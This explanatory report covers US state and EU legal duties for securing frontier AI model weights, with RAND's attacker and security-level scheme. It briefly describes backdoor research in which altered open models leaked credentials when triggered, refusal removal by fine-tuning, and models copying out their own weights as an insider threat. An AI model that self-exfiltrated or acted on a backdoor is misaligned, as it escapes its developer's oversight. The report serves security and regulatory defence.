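# Legal duties to secure the weights of frontier AI models

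## Why laws now address the security of AI model weights

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have placed duties on the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to protect the weights of their most capable models and to report some breaches. Before then, companies largely decided for themselves how well to guard their weights. The argument for regulation starts with what an outsider could do with a copy.

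### What a copy is worth

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, the weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, the architecture. To continue a piece of text, the software converts the text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with the weights through many layers to get a probability for every possible next word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is meaningless. Training adjusts the weights slightly, a great many times, until the model predicts text well. Such a model has billions of weights, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, and nearly everything it can do depends on their final values.

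Finding those values costs far more than using them. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished file avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind the model. The thief would still need hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, which an attacker might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. These figures are from 2024, but the gap is so wide that even with large errors in either, running a stolen model would cost far less than training one.

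The developer also cannot supervise how the copy is used when it runs on the user's own machine. Most of the leading developers keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic, for instance, banned accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News notes that it could do so partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

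Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the weights can undo it. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warned that further training, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance. A thief would have the same kind of file and could probably alter it in the same ways. The developer cannot recall or patch the stolen copy.

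The most awkward objection to these duties is that stealing a secret model gains little if anyone can download an open one nearly as good. For now, open models still seem to lag. The Chinese company Moonshot concedes that its Kimi K3, among the strongest open models, trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the public benefit of securing weights will shrink wherever open models catch up. RAND concluded that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. California's and New York's laws are likewise limited to "unreleased" weights.

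### Theft, leaks, insiders and tampering

Theft in the ordinary sense means that an outsider breaks in and copies the file. RAND listed 38 methods that could contribute to this, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-in. Some cost little. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original weights are still in place. RAND reported that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

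When a model's weights leak publicly, anyone with the hardware can use it, whereas an intelligence service that steals a model has strong reason to keep it secret. RAND counted one clear case and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Passwords do not stop insiders, such as employees or contractors, from stealing weights they are already authorised to use. Developers can defend against this by giving fewer people access and requiring those people to use software that lets them run the model without giving them the file. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people is cut drastically, for example to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary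 or unworkable.

Security specialists use "exfiltration" for any unauthorised transfer of weights out of secure storage, and "self-exfiltration" for a transfer made by the model itself.

Tampering is a different kind of harm because the weights never have to leave the developer's systems. Someone with write access changes them, and the developer keeps using the altered model. Help Net Security describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. When the backdoor was triggered inside a coding tool, the model disclosed a project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both teams worked on models they could freely download, so their results do not show that an intruder could get write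 access at a frontier developer, but they suggest that an intruder who did would be hard to catch. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend using cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file matches the original, because testing a model's behaviour cannot establish that.

The two state laws cover all of these cases. The framework they require must address how a developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the summary in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. RAND's report is narrower and deals only with theft, copying and mimicry (training a second model to imitate the first). A developer could therefore score well on RAND's scale while saying little about tampering.

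### RAND's attackers and security levels

That scale is now commonly used to describe weight security, and it helps in reading the laws. RAND built it from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. RAND first defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then worked with the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of attack was for each class. Finally, it defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) and listed measures for each. Each level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 corresponds to OC3.

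Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

| Class and level | Attackers | Resources for one operation | What a system at this level achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
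| OC2, SL2 | Individual professionals; capable groups making a modest effort | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
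| OC4, SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Likely stops most such operations |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

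RAND deliberately uses weaker wording toward the bottom of the table. For SL5, it says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop attacks at that level. In 2024 it judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The attacks that SL4 is meant to stop are a realistic threat, because the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of them a year.

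The measures get more intrusive at higher security levels. SL2 mostly involves applying good practice without gaps, including storing weights only on servers, keeping encryption keys in a management system and getting outside reviews. SL3 adds restricted interfaces, a programme against insider threats and a second independent layer of security. By SL4, the developer needs hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At SL5, it must keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users.

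The scale is more trustworthy at its lower end than at its upper end. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the lists as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

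Work published in 2026 has brought the levels closer to being a standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the middle level into 262 controls, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue and designed to be introduced in steps over six to 12 months. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) attempts something similar for data centres at the top level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scheme to research know-how, so they relabel the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights. RAND's scale estimates what it takes to reach each level, but it still does not specify which level a given model should have.

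### How the question reached legislators

Developers have a commercial reason to protect something that cost them so much, and one could argue that this is reason enough. RAND's answer was that the reason is real but too small. A company that loses its weights loses money, whereas people outside the company bear the harm if the thief uses them for a cyberattack or a weapon. A security team that weighs only the company's losses will tend to spend too little, and its particular view of the threat may have consequences far beyond the firm. RAND left open whether regulation or voluntary commitments should correct this. Since 2024 legislators have answered as follows:

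- 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have required cybersecurity protections before training began.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission releases the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's own duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It takes effect in January 2026.
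- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), with amendments to follow.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amended text, which is much closer to California's.
- July 2026: Illinois adopts SB 315, a similar law that adds independent audits.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
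- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect, and SB 315 starts at the beginning of the same year.

SB 53 is a reduced version of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. It omits the earlier bill's pre-training duties, mandatory shutdown capability and annual audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature passed a stricter text in June 2025, but the March 2026 amendment moved toward California's model and adopted its revenue test for the largest developers. In preparation for applying the law, New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and a week later the Attorney General announced a unit for AI enforcement.

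Congress could still displace the state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute at the start of December 2026. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order is not a statute and does not itself override them. The more serious prospect is the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York use. One clause would stop states from adding substantive duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the state laws. On 19 November, however, one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that turns the clause into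 a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the full revised text was not yet public. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which probably improves the floor's chances, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what shape AI legislation would take.

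Between them, these texts require developers to protect their models, describe how they do so, and report incidents. The duty to protect is clearest in Europe. As CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to ensure the models' cyber and physical security. The Code adds detail and has each signatory name the attackers it intends to withstand. In California and New York, the largest developers must publish a framework that covers, among many other things, how they secure unreleased weights. They must then comply with it, so the protections the law can enforce are largely those the developer wrote down. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" under the state laws and "serious incidents" under the AI Act, terms that are defined separately.

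## Which models and developers the duties cover

In California and New York, the duty to secure weights depends on how much computing power went into a model and how much the developer and its affiliates earn. The EU has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, so its rules also cover smaller companies. But its Code lets a developer stop applying the security commitment once a more capable model is free to download. The state laws have no such exemption.

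### The state thresholds

Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For example, a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

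A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. A company therefore qualifies from the first day of a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether its partly trained weights count, because the definition of a frontier model refers to one that "was trained" above the threshold. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with little computing power probably does not qualify, since it has not used the required amount itself. The New York act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

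A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include parent and sister companies, so a small laboratory counts as large if its corporate group exceeds that threshold. California's legislators first set the threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill.

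Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, on matters such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and the duty to secure weights is one item in that framework. They must also add risk assessments to their transparency reports and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A smaller developer with an equally capable model has no duty under these laws to secure its weights, although it must report a theft that results in death or bodily injury. It would face no civil penalty for failing to report, because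 those penalties apply only to large developers.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such list, and Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that its regulators must work out for themselves which developers the law covers.

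Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. The Assembly committee expected this problem to grow because more efficient training could produce a dangerous model with less computation. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but only the legislature can adopt them.

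### The EU threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU duties but not to either state law.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Assembly committee's analysis lists some of the criteria the Commission may consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, and its market reach, one sign of which is having 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical criteria do not cover. A provider can also argue that its model should not be designated even though it exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

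That second route may become important. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would face these obligations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and set up a fast way to contest the presumption. If it does neither, rules written for a handful of companies will apply to many more. Smaller companies may give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, but they are not exempt from the security commitment.

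### What "unreleased" means

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how a large developer secures "unreleased model weights", and New York's act uses the same phrase. Neither law defines "unreleased". On a broad reading, the word covers all weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model it sells through an app or programming interface. On a narrow reading, it covers only the weights of models that the developer has not yet deployed, which would exclude a model already on sale.

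Both statutes define "deploy" as giving a third party a frontier model to use, change, copy or build into other software, whether through an interface or as a download. This favours the broad reading, because the legislature could have used the defined term and written "undeployed". It chose a different word and applied it to the weights, which customers of a closed model never receive.

The best evidence for the narrow reading is in the same section of the statute, which requires the transparency report that accompanies deployment to give the model's "release date". For a closed model, this can only be the date it became available to customers, so the legislature used "release" at least once to mean deployment. Courts often presume that a word keeps its meaning throughout a statute. The drafters never distinguished releasing a model from releasing its weights, though one could argue that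 the two differ.

The committee analysis supports both readings of "unreleased". Its summary of the cybersecurity item refers to safeguards for "model weights" without the word "unreleased", which would be a strange omission if the item excluded every model on the market. But the next page describes deployed models as ones that "have been released". DWT's commentary repeats the statutory phrase without interpreting it.

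Specialists tend to use "release" in the sense the broad reading depends on. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) use it for decisions about whether to make a system's components available, and treat access separately. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) criticized California's vetoed SB 1047 for using "deploy" and "release" without defining either. It proposed keeping "release" for handing over weights and code, and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. SB 53's drafters then defined one of the two words, but their definition covers both activities.

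The broad reading looks stronger, mostly because under the narrow one the duty would lapse on the day a closed model went on sale, even though its weights would still be secret and no less useful to a thief. A cautious developer will assume that the duty continues. New York's new oversight office could settle the question there by rule, but California's agency, as DWT notes, lacks similarly broad rulemaking power.

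Some sharing arrangements are hard to classify even on the broad reading. Giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation is not deployment under either statute, so those weights remain unreleased whichever reading is right. Licensing a private copy to a business customer is deployment, but whether it also releases the weights depends on whether "release" means giving them to anyone or only to the public.

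### When the EU duty starts and ends

The Code also refers to "unreleased model parameters", but its wording is much less open to dispute because it specifies when the duty ends. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect a model until its parameters are publicly available for download or the signatories have securely deleted them. Selling access through an interface or granting a private licence does not end the duty.

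The duty applies throughout "the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. Signatories may phase in the controls as the model becomes more capable, so an early training checkpoint can have lighter protection than the finished model.

It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Kwon and Casper describe a tension in the Act, which exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service but defines "putting into service" to include the developer's own use. A company could present an internal model as research while relying on it for daily work. The Code's lifecycle duty narrows this gap for signatories, but a company that has not signed could still rely on the exemption. In California and New York, the weights of an internal model are unreleased on either reading, since no third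 party has received the model.

Commitment 6 of the Code does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reason for this exemption is that guarding a model has limited benefit when a better one is free. How long a developer must protect a model therefore depends partly on how quickly other companies release open models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. A closed model might finish training on 1 March and go on sale on 1 June. If that lag held, an open model would match it around 1 October. The exemption would begin somewhat later, because it requires the closed model to be inferior. The Code would have protected the finished model for a little over seven months, including three before launch. California's duty, on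 the broad reading, would continue. The company would probably have a newer model by then, and Commitment 6 would apply to it separately.

Four months is an average that may not fit any particular model. A closed model might fall behind an open one at general reasoning while remaining far better at finding software vulnerabilities, and Commitment 6 does not specify which capabilities count or how to measure them. Elsewhere, the Code is more exact. To treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a signatory must show that the model's scores on general and risk-specific benchmarks are all equal or lower, within a negligible margin of error, and must allow for uncertainty. A developer could apply the same test to "inferior", and there is a good argument that it should, because the Code requires signatories to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic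 risk. But a company that preferred an overall average could point out that the drafters did not include this test in Commitment 6.

The Code's glossary provides that comparisons under Commitment 6 concern a single version of a model, so the result may depend on which version is compared. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests may look weaker than an open rival, while an internal version without those refusals looks stronger. The two may have nearly identical weights, and a thief who took the first could try to remove its refusals. Exempting the safer version would then leave most of the other version's value exposed to theft.

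A developer exempt from Commitment 6 must still meet the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that relied on a doubtful comparison to claim the exemption could therefore still have to justify its security to the AI Office.

### Four cases

The table applies these tests to four kinds of model. Each model exceeds 10^26 operations, and every developer except the one in the third row is large. The EU column is for developers that have signed the Code.

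| Case | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Closed flagship, sold through an interface | Duty applies before launch, and afterwards on the broad reading | Duty applies until the model is inferior to an open one |
| Open-weight model before its release | Duty applies until publication on either reading | Duty applies until publication, unless a better open model already exists |
| Small laboratory above the compute threshold | No duty to secure weights | Same duty as for a large company |
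| Retired model whose weights the developer keeps | Duty continues on the broad reading only | Duty continues until deletion, unless the model is inferior to an open one |

Securing weights can matter even when a developer plans to publish them, because it may still be testing the model and could decide to delay or cancel the release. A leak would remove that option. After publication there is nothing left to keep secret. *SB 53 FAQs*, which discussed an earlier version of the California bill, similarly explained that open-source developers would have to follow their safety protocols but would not be responsible for controlling a model after its public release. In the EU, an open model needs protection before release only if it is among the most capable open models, because weaker ones are exempt from the start.

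If a small laboratory's revenue is $300 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, its state duty to secure weights begins in January 2028, no matter how dangerous its models were before then. The duty could begin sooner if a large company bought the laboratory, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

The AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any general-purpose models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's chairs named in July 2025 as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. By the deadline, these three models will be more than two years old. If open models stay anywhere near four months behind the frontier, they will have overtaken all three in most respects, and Commitment 6 will probably no longer apply to the three older models.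 The extra time therefore makes little difference to weight security under the Code, except for an old model that still leads in some dangerous capability. The state definitions have no cut-off date, so an older model counts if its training exceeded 10^26 operations.

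## The EU standard: which attackers a developer must be able to stop

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not specify which attackers that protection must withstand. Under the Code, each signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and well-funded outside groups such as crime syndicates, but they need to include foreign governments only if the signatory expects them to attack.

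### How "adequate" becomes a Security Goal

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) repeats the Act's phrase about adequate protection in Commitment 6 and adds a purpose, requiring signatories to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable". Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For a risk such as large-scale cyberattacks, it defines tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and justifies how it uses them. It must also leave a safety margin in case someone gets around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem.

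Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a Security Goal specifying the attackers its security is meant to withstand. The Goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". This list follows the word "including", which makes it a minimum under the Code's glossary, so a signatory cannot leave out a threat because it considers it unlikely. Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the Goal, starting from a list in an appendix.

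In setting the Goal, a signatory must consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. For example, a developer that expects its next model to be far better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities must consider now who would want to steal that model. Its framework must also outline the security it would need at each capability tier and estimate when it will reach the next tier. Even SL3, RAND's middle security level, takes six to 12 months to build, so a developer that waited for the new model's test results before starting work could have the model well before it had the defences.

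### What signing the Code settles

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission (2025), providers "can rely on this chapter to comply" with their duties for models with systemic risk, and recital 117 of the Act says they should be able to use codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, a Swiss legal commentary, goes further and treats compliance with the Code as creating a presumption of conformity. That looks too strong, because the Code describes itself as only a guide and not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that sets a sensible Security Goal and meets it has a good argument that its protection is adequate, but the AI Office could still disagree, for example if the Goal left out attackers with an obvious interest in the model.

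A developer that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same duty under Article 55(1)(d). It can show compliance through what the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls "other appropriate methods", and it need not write a Security Goal or use the Code's definitions of attackers. It must still satisfy the AI Office that its protection is adequate, which would be hard without explaining whom the protection is meant to stop. A general security certificate would probably not be enough, because it may show that a company manages its security in an orderly way but not that its protection would stop a team of professional thieves.

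The AI Office will probably compare any alternative with the Code, which CSET called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Code may not remain the benchmark for long. Its drafters described an earlier version as a possible bridge to a harmonised European standard, and datenrecht.ch expects such standards from August 2027.

### The attackers every signatory must plan for

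The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors with the following resources:

- a team roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months to spend on the operation
- a total budget of up to EUR 1 million
- major attack infrastructure that they already have
- no existing access to the target organisation

This is very close to OC3, the middle of RAND's attacker classes, but with the budget in euros rather than dollars. The two are similar because earlier drafts of the Code used RAND's levels by name.

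RAND classifies attackers mainly by the resources behind an operation, whereas the Code's definition also excludes every state. If an intelligence service assigned ten people and half a million euros to stealing a model, the operation would fall outside the Code's definition even if the team was no more capable than a crime syndicate. The exclusion makes little practical difference for operations of this size, because defences that stop the syndicate should also stop most comparable state teams. It becomes important when a state commits more people, money and time than any criminal group could.

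The Code is also less exact than RAND about how well the defences must work. Under RAND's framework, a system at SL3 should be likely to stop OC3 attackers. Under the Code, a signatory names the attackers that its security is "intended to protect against" and must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Two developers could therefore have identical Security Goals even if one accepts a one-in-three chance that a determined syndicate succeeds and the other accepts one in 20.

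A separate and much broader definition covers insiders. It includes hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. The examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get hired. They also include a model that copies its own weights out of storage, so a signatory has to secure the weights against its own model.

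The definition of insider threats, unlike that of outside attackers, sets no limit on budget or skill and does not exclude states. It therefore covers an engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Every signatory must plan for this form of state espionage, even if its Security Goal excludes governments.

### When a developer must plan for states

The Code never names states as attackers and covers them only as "other expected threat actors". Measure 6.1 gives no test for when a developer should expect them, other than the capabilities of its models. A developer that does expect them must include them in its Security Goal, because the goal must cover at least all expected attackers. The developer therefore breaks its commitment if its own security team lists foreign intelligence agencies among the likely thieves but its Security Goal omits them.

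A developer's duty is less clear when it claims to expect no such attack. The claim would be hard to believe from the companies with the most capable models, because the leading cyber powers can often mount operations at OC4, the level of state agencies' standard work. It is more plausible from a company whose model is only slightly better than the best open one, since a state would gain less from stealing its model.

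Developers also have a reason to keep the Goal narrow, because Measure 6.2 requires them to put in place security that meets it. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, so a developer that included the strongest states' top-priority operations in its Goal might be promising security it could not deliver.

Other parts of the Code discourage a narrow Security Goal. A signatory must consider the risk of theft by a state when deciding whether overall risk is acceptable, even if its Goal does not mention states. Samwald and colleagues list vulnerability to exfiltration and weak infrastructure security among the possible sources of systemic risk. The signatory must also describe its Goal in the report it files with the AI Office for each model, which makes an implausibly narrow Goal easier to challenge. Still, two companies with equally capable models could set Goals one RAND level apart, and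 each could defend its choice under the Code.

### What earlier drafts required

Two of the Code's three published drafts set a fixed minimum, as the table shows.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers and insiders | SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Must appear in the Security Goal, with no fixed level |
| State attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects them | SL4 or equivalent required if the developer reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | Must appear in the Security Goal if the developer expects them, with no fixed level |
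| Listed controls | Required | Illustrative examples | Required, but the developer may use alternatives that achieve the same objective |
| Unpublished research know-how | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned in Commitment 6 |

The first draft, from November 2024, described types of protection, such as access control, monitoring and accredited security reviews. Developers were to scale these to the severity of the risk and to their own size, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Some respondents wanted more concrete measures, so the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) specified a security level, SL3. The drafters believed this level was appropriate and expected feedback on it.

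Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) criticised "overly prescriptive expectations for security mitigations", including the rules on how to protect stored weights. It asked for measures based on risk and outcomes, with the detail left to technical standards where feasible. It did not mention SL3. The two-page paper went to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025).

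The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) responded to such complaints by giving companies more flexibility. It turned the required controls into examples and kept SL3 as the outcome that developers had to achieve by whatever means they chose. It also replaced encouragement to defend against state attackers with a requirement to reach SL4 when a developer could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers. It added AI models to the insider threats, in case a model turned against its developer during internal use.

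The final Code dropped RAND's levels. It cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its security against when it reports to the AI Office. The drafters explained their changes in notes to the second and third drafts, but the final text of Commitment 6 has no such note, so their reason can only be inferred. They may have preferred to write RAND's description of the attacker into the glossary so that a European code would not depend on an American research organisation's scale.

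Industry pressure is another possible explanation. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covered a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. The accusation concerned the Code in general, so it is weak evidence about why SL3 disappeared.

The change matters less for defending against outside criminals and insiders than against states. The glossary's attackers are almost the same as OC3, so a developer that really meets the minimum Security Goal should end up near SL3, although the AI Office can no longer cite SL3 itself as a requirement. Against states, the third draft required a developer that foresaw an OC4 attack to reach SL4, whereas the final Code requires it to name the attacker and choose security that it considers sufficient.

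The final commitment also narrowed the duty by dropping research know-how. It refers only to models and their physical infrastructure, whereas both drafts covered algorithmic insights and the third draft added training data and code. Someone who steals these could train a similar model without touching the weights.

### Fixed minimum or developer's choice

The main argument for a fixed minimum is that a developer choosing which attackers to plan for also decides how much risk other people bear, and competition encourages it to protect them less. Strong protection slows research because fewer employees can work directly with the weights, so a company that aims for SL4 is at a disadvantage against a rival whose Goal covers fewer attackers. A common minimum would slow both companies.

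A fixed level would also be easier to supervise, because the AI Office could compare a developer's defences with a published description of SL3 or SL4. As things stand, the Office may first have to argue with the developer about which attackers are realistic, and the developer will usually know more about attacks on its own systems.

Supporters of letting developers set the Goal can reply that models differ too much for a single security level. The EU duties may eventually cover hundreds of models, few of which would interest an intelligence service. This is a good argument against requiring SL4 for every model, but a weaker one against requiring SL3, because models less capable than an open-weight model are already exempt.

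Microsoft warned that detailed rules would lock in practices that are changing quickly. This applies mainly to lists of controls. A standard that describes attackers by their people, time and money goes out of date more slowly, because it becomes more demanding as the same team gets better tools. Ten professionals with a million euros will be able to do more in 2028 than they could in 2025, so signatories will have to improve their security even if the Code doesn't change.

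The best reason for discretion is that nobody knows how to guarantee protection against the strongest states, so a rule that required SL5 of everyone might be impossible to obey. But this does not justify leaving ordinary state operations out of the standard, since RAND thought a well-defended developer could mostly stop them.

The third draft handled this better than the final Code. It required SL4 only where a developer could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers, which spared smaller models, and it did not require SL5. "Reasonably foresee" is also closer to an objective test than "expected", because a developer could not avoid it by failing to consider the threat. The AI Office could restore some of this without amending the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. If the Office issued guidance that developers of the most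 capable models should expect attacks by states, signatories developing those models would have to include state attackers in their Security Goals.

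## The security controls listed in the EU code

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the defences that Measure 6.2 requires. Parts 4.1 to 4.4 contain 18 controls, ranging from email filters to hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs, and part 4.5 adds testing and review. The controls block most of the routes an outside thief would try first, but they do much less against an employee with permission to use the weights, a compromised supplier or an intruder who has taken over an approved machine. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the full text to download.

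### How binding the list is

Each control in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it. For example, one objective is to make social engineering (tricking employees) less likely to succeed, and the measure is to filter email for suspicious links and attachments. A signatory may replace the measure, for instance because its infrastructure works differently, but the replacement must achieve the same objective, and the signatory must explain in the Model Report it files with the AI Office why the replacement is justified.

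The phrase "as appropriate" loosens two of the 18 controls, encryption and confidential computing. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can therefore argue that a control is technically unsuitable, or that it is unnecessary for a modest model, but the definition gives little support for skipping a control merely because it is expensive.

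Measure 6.2 lets signatories phase in the controls only as a model's capabilities grow, so a late hardware delivery would not by itself justify a delay. Even all the listed controls together may not be enough for a developer whose Security Goal includes defending against intelligence agencies.

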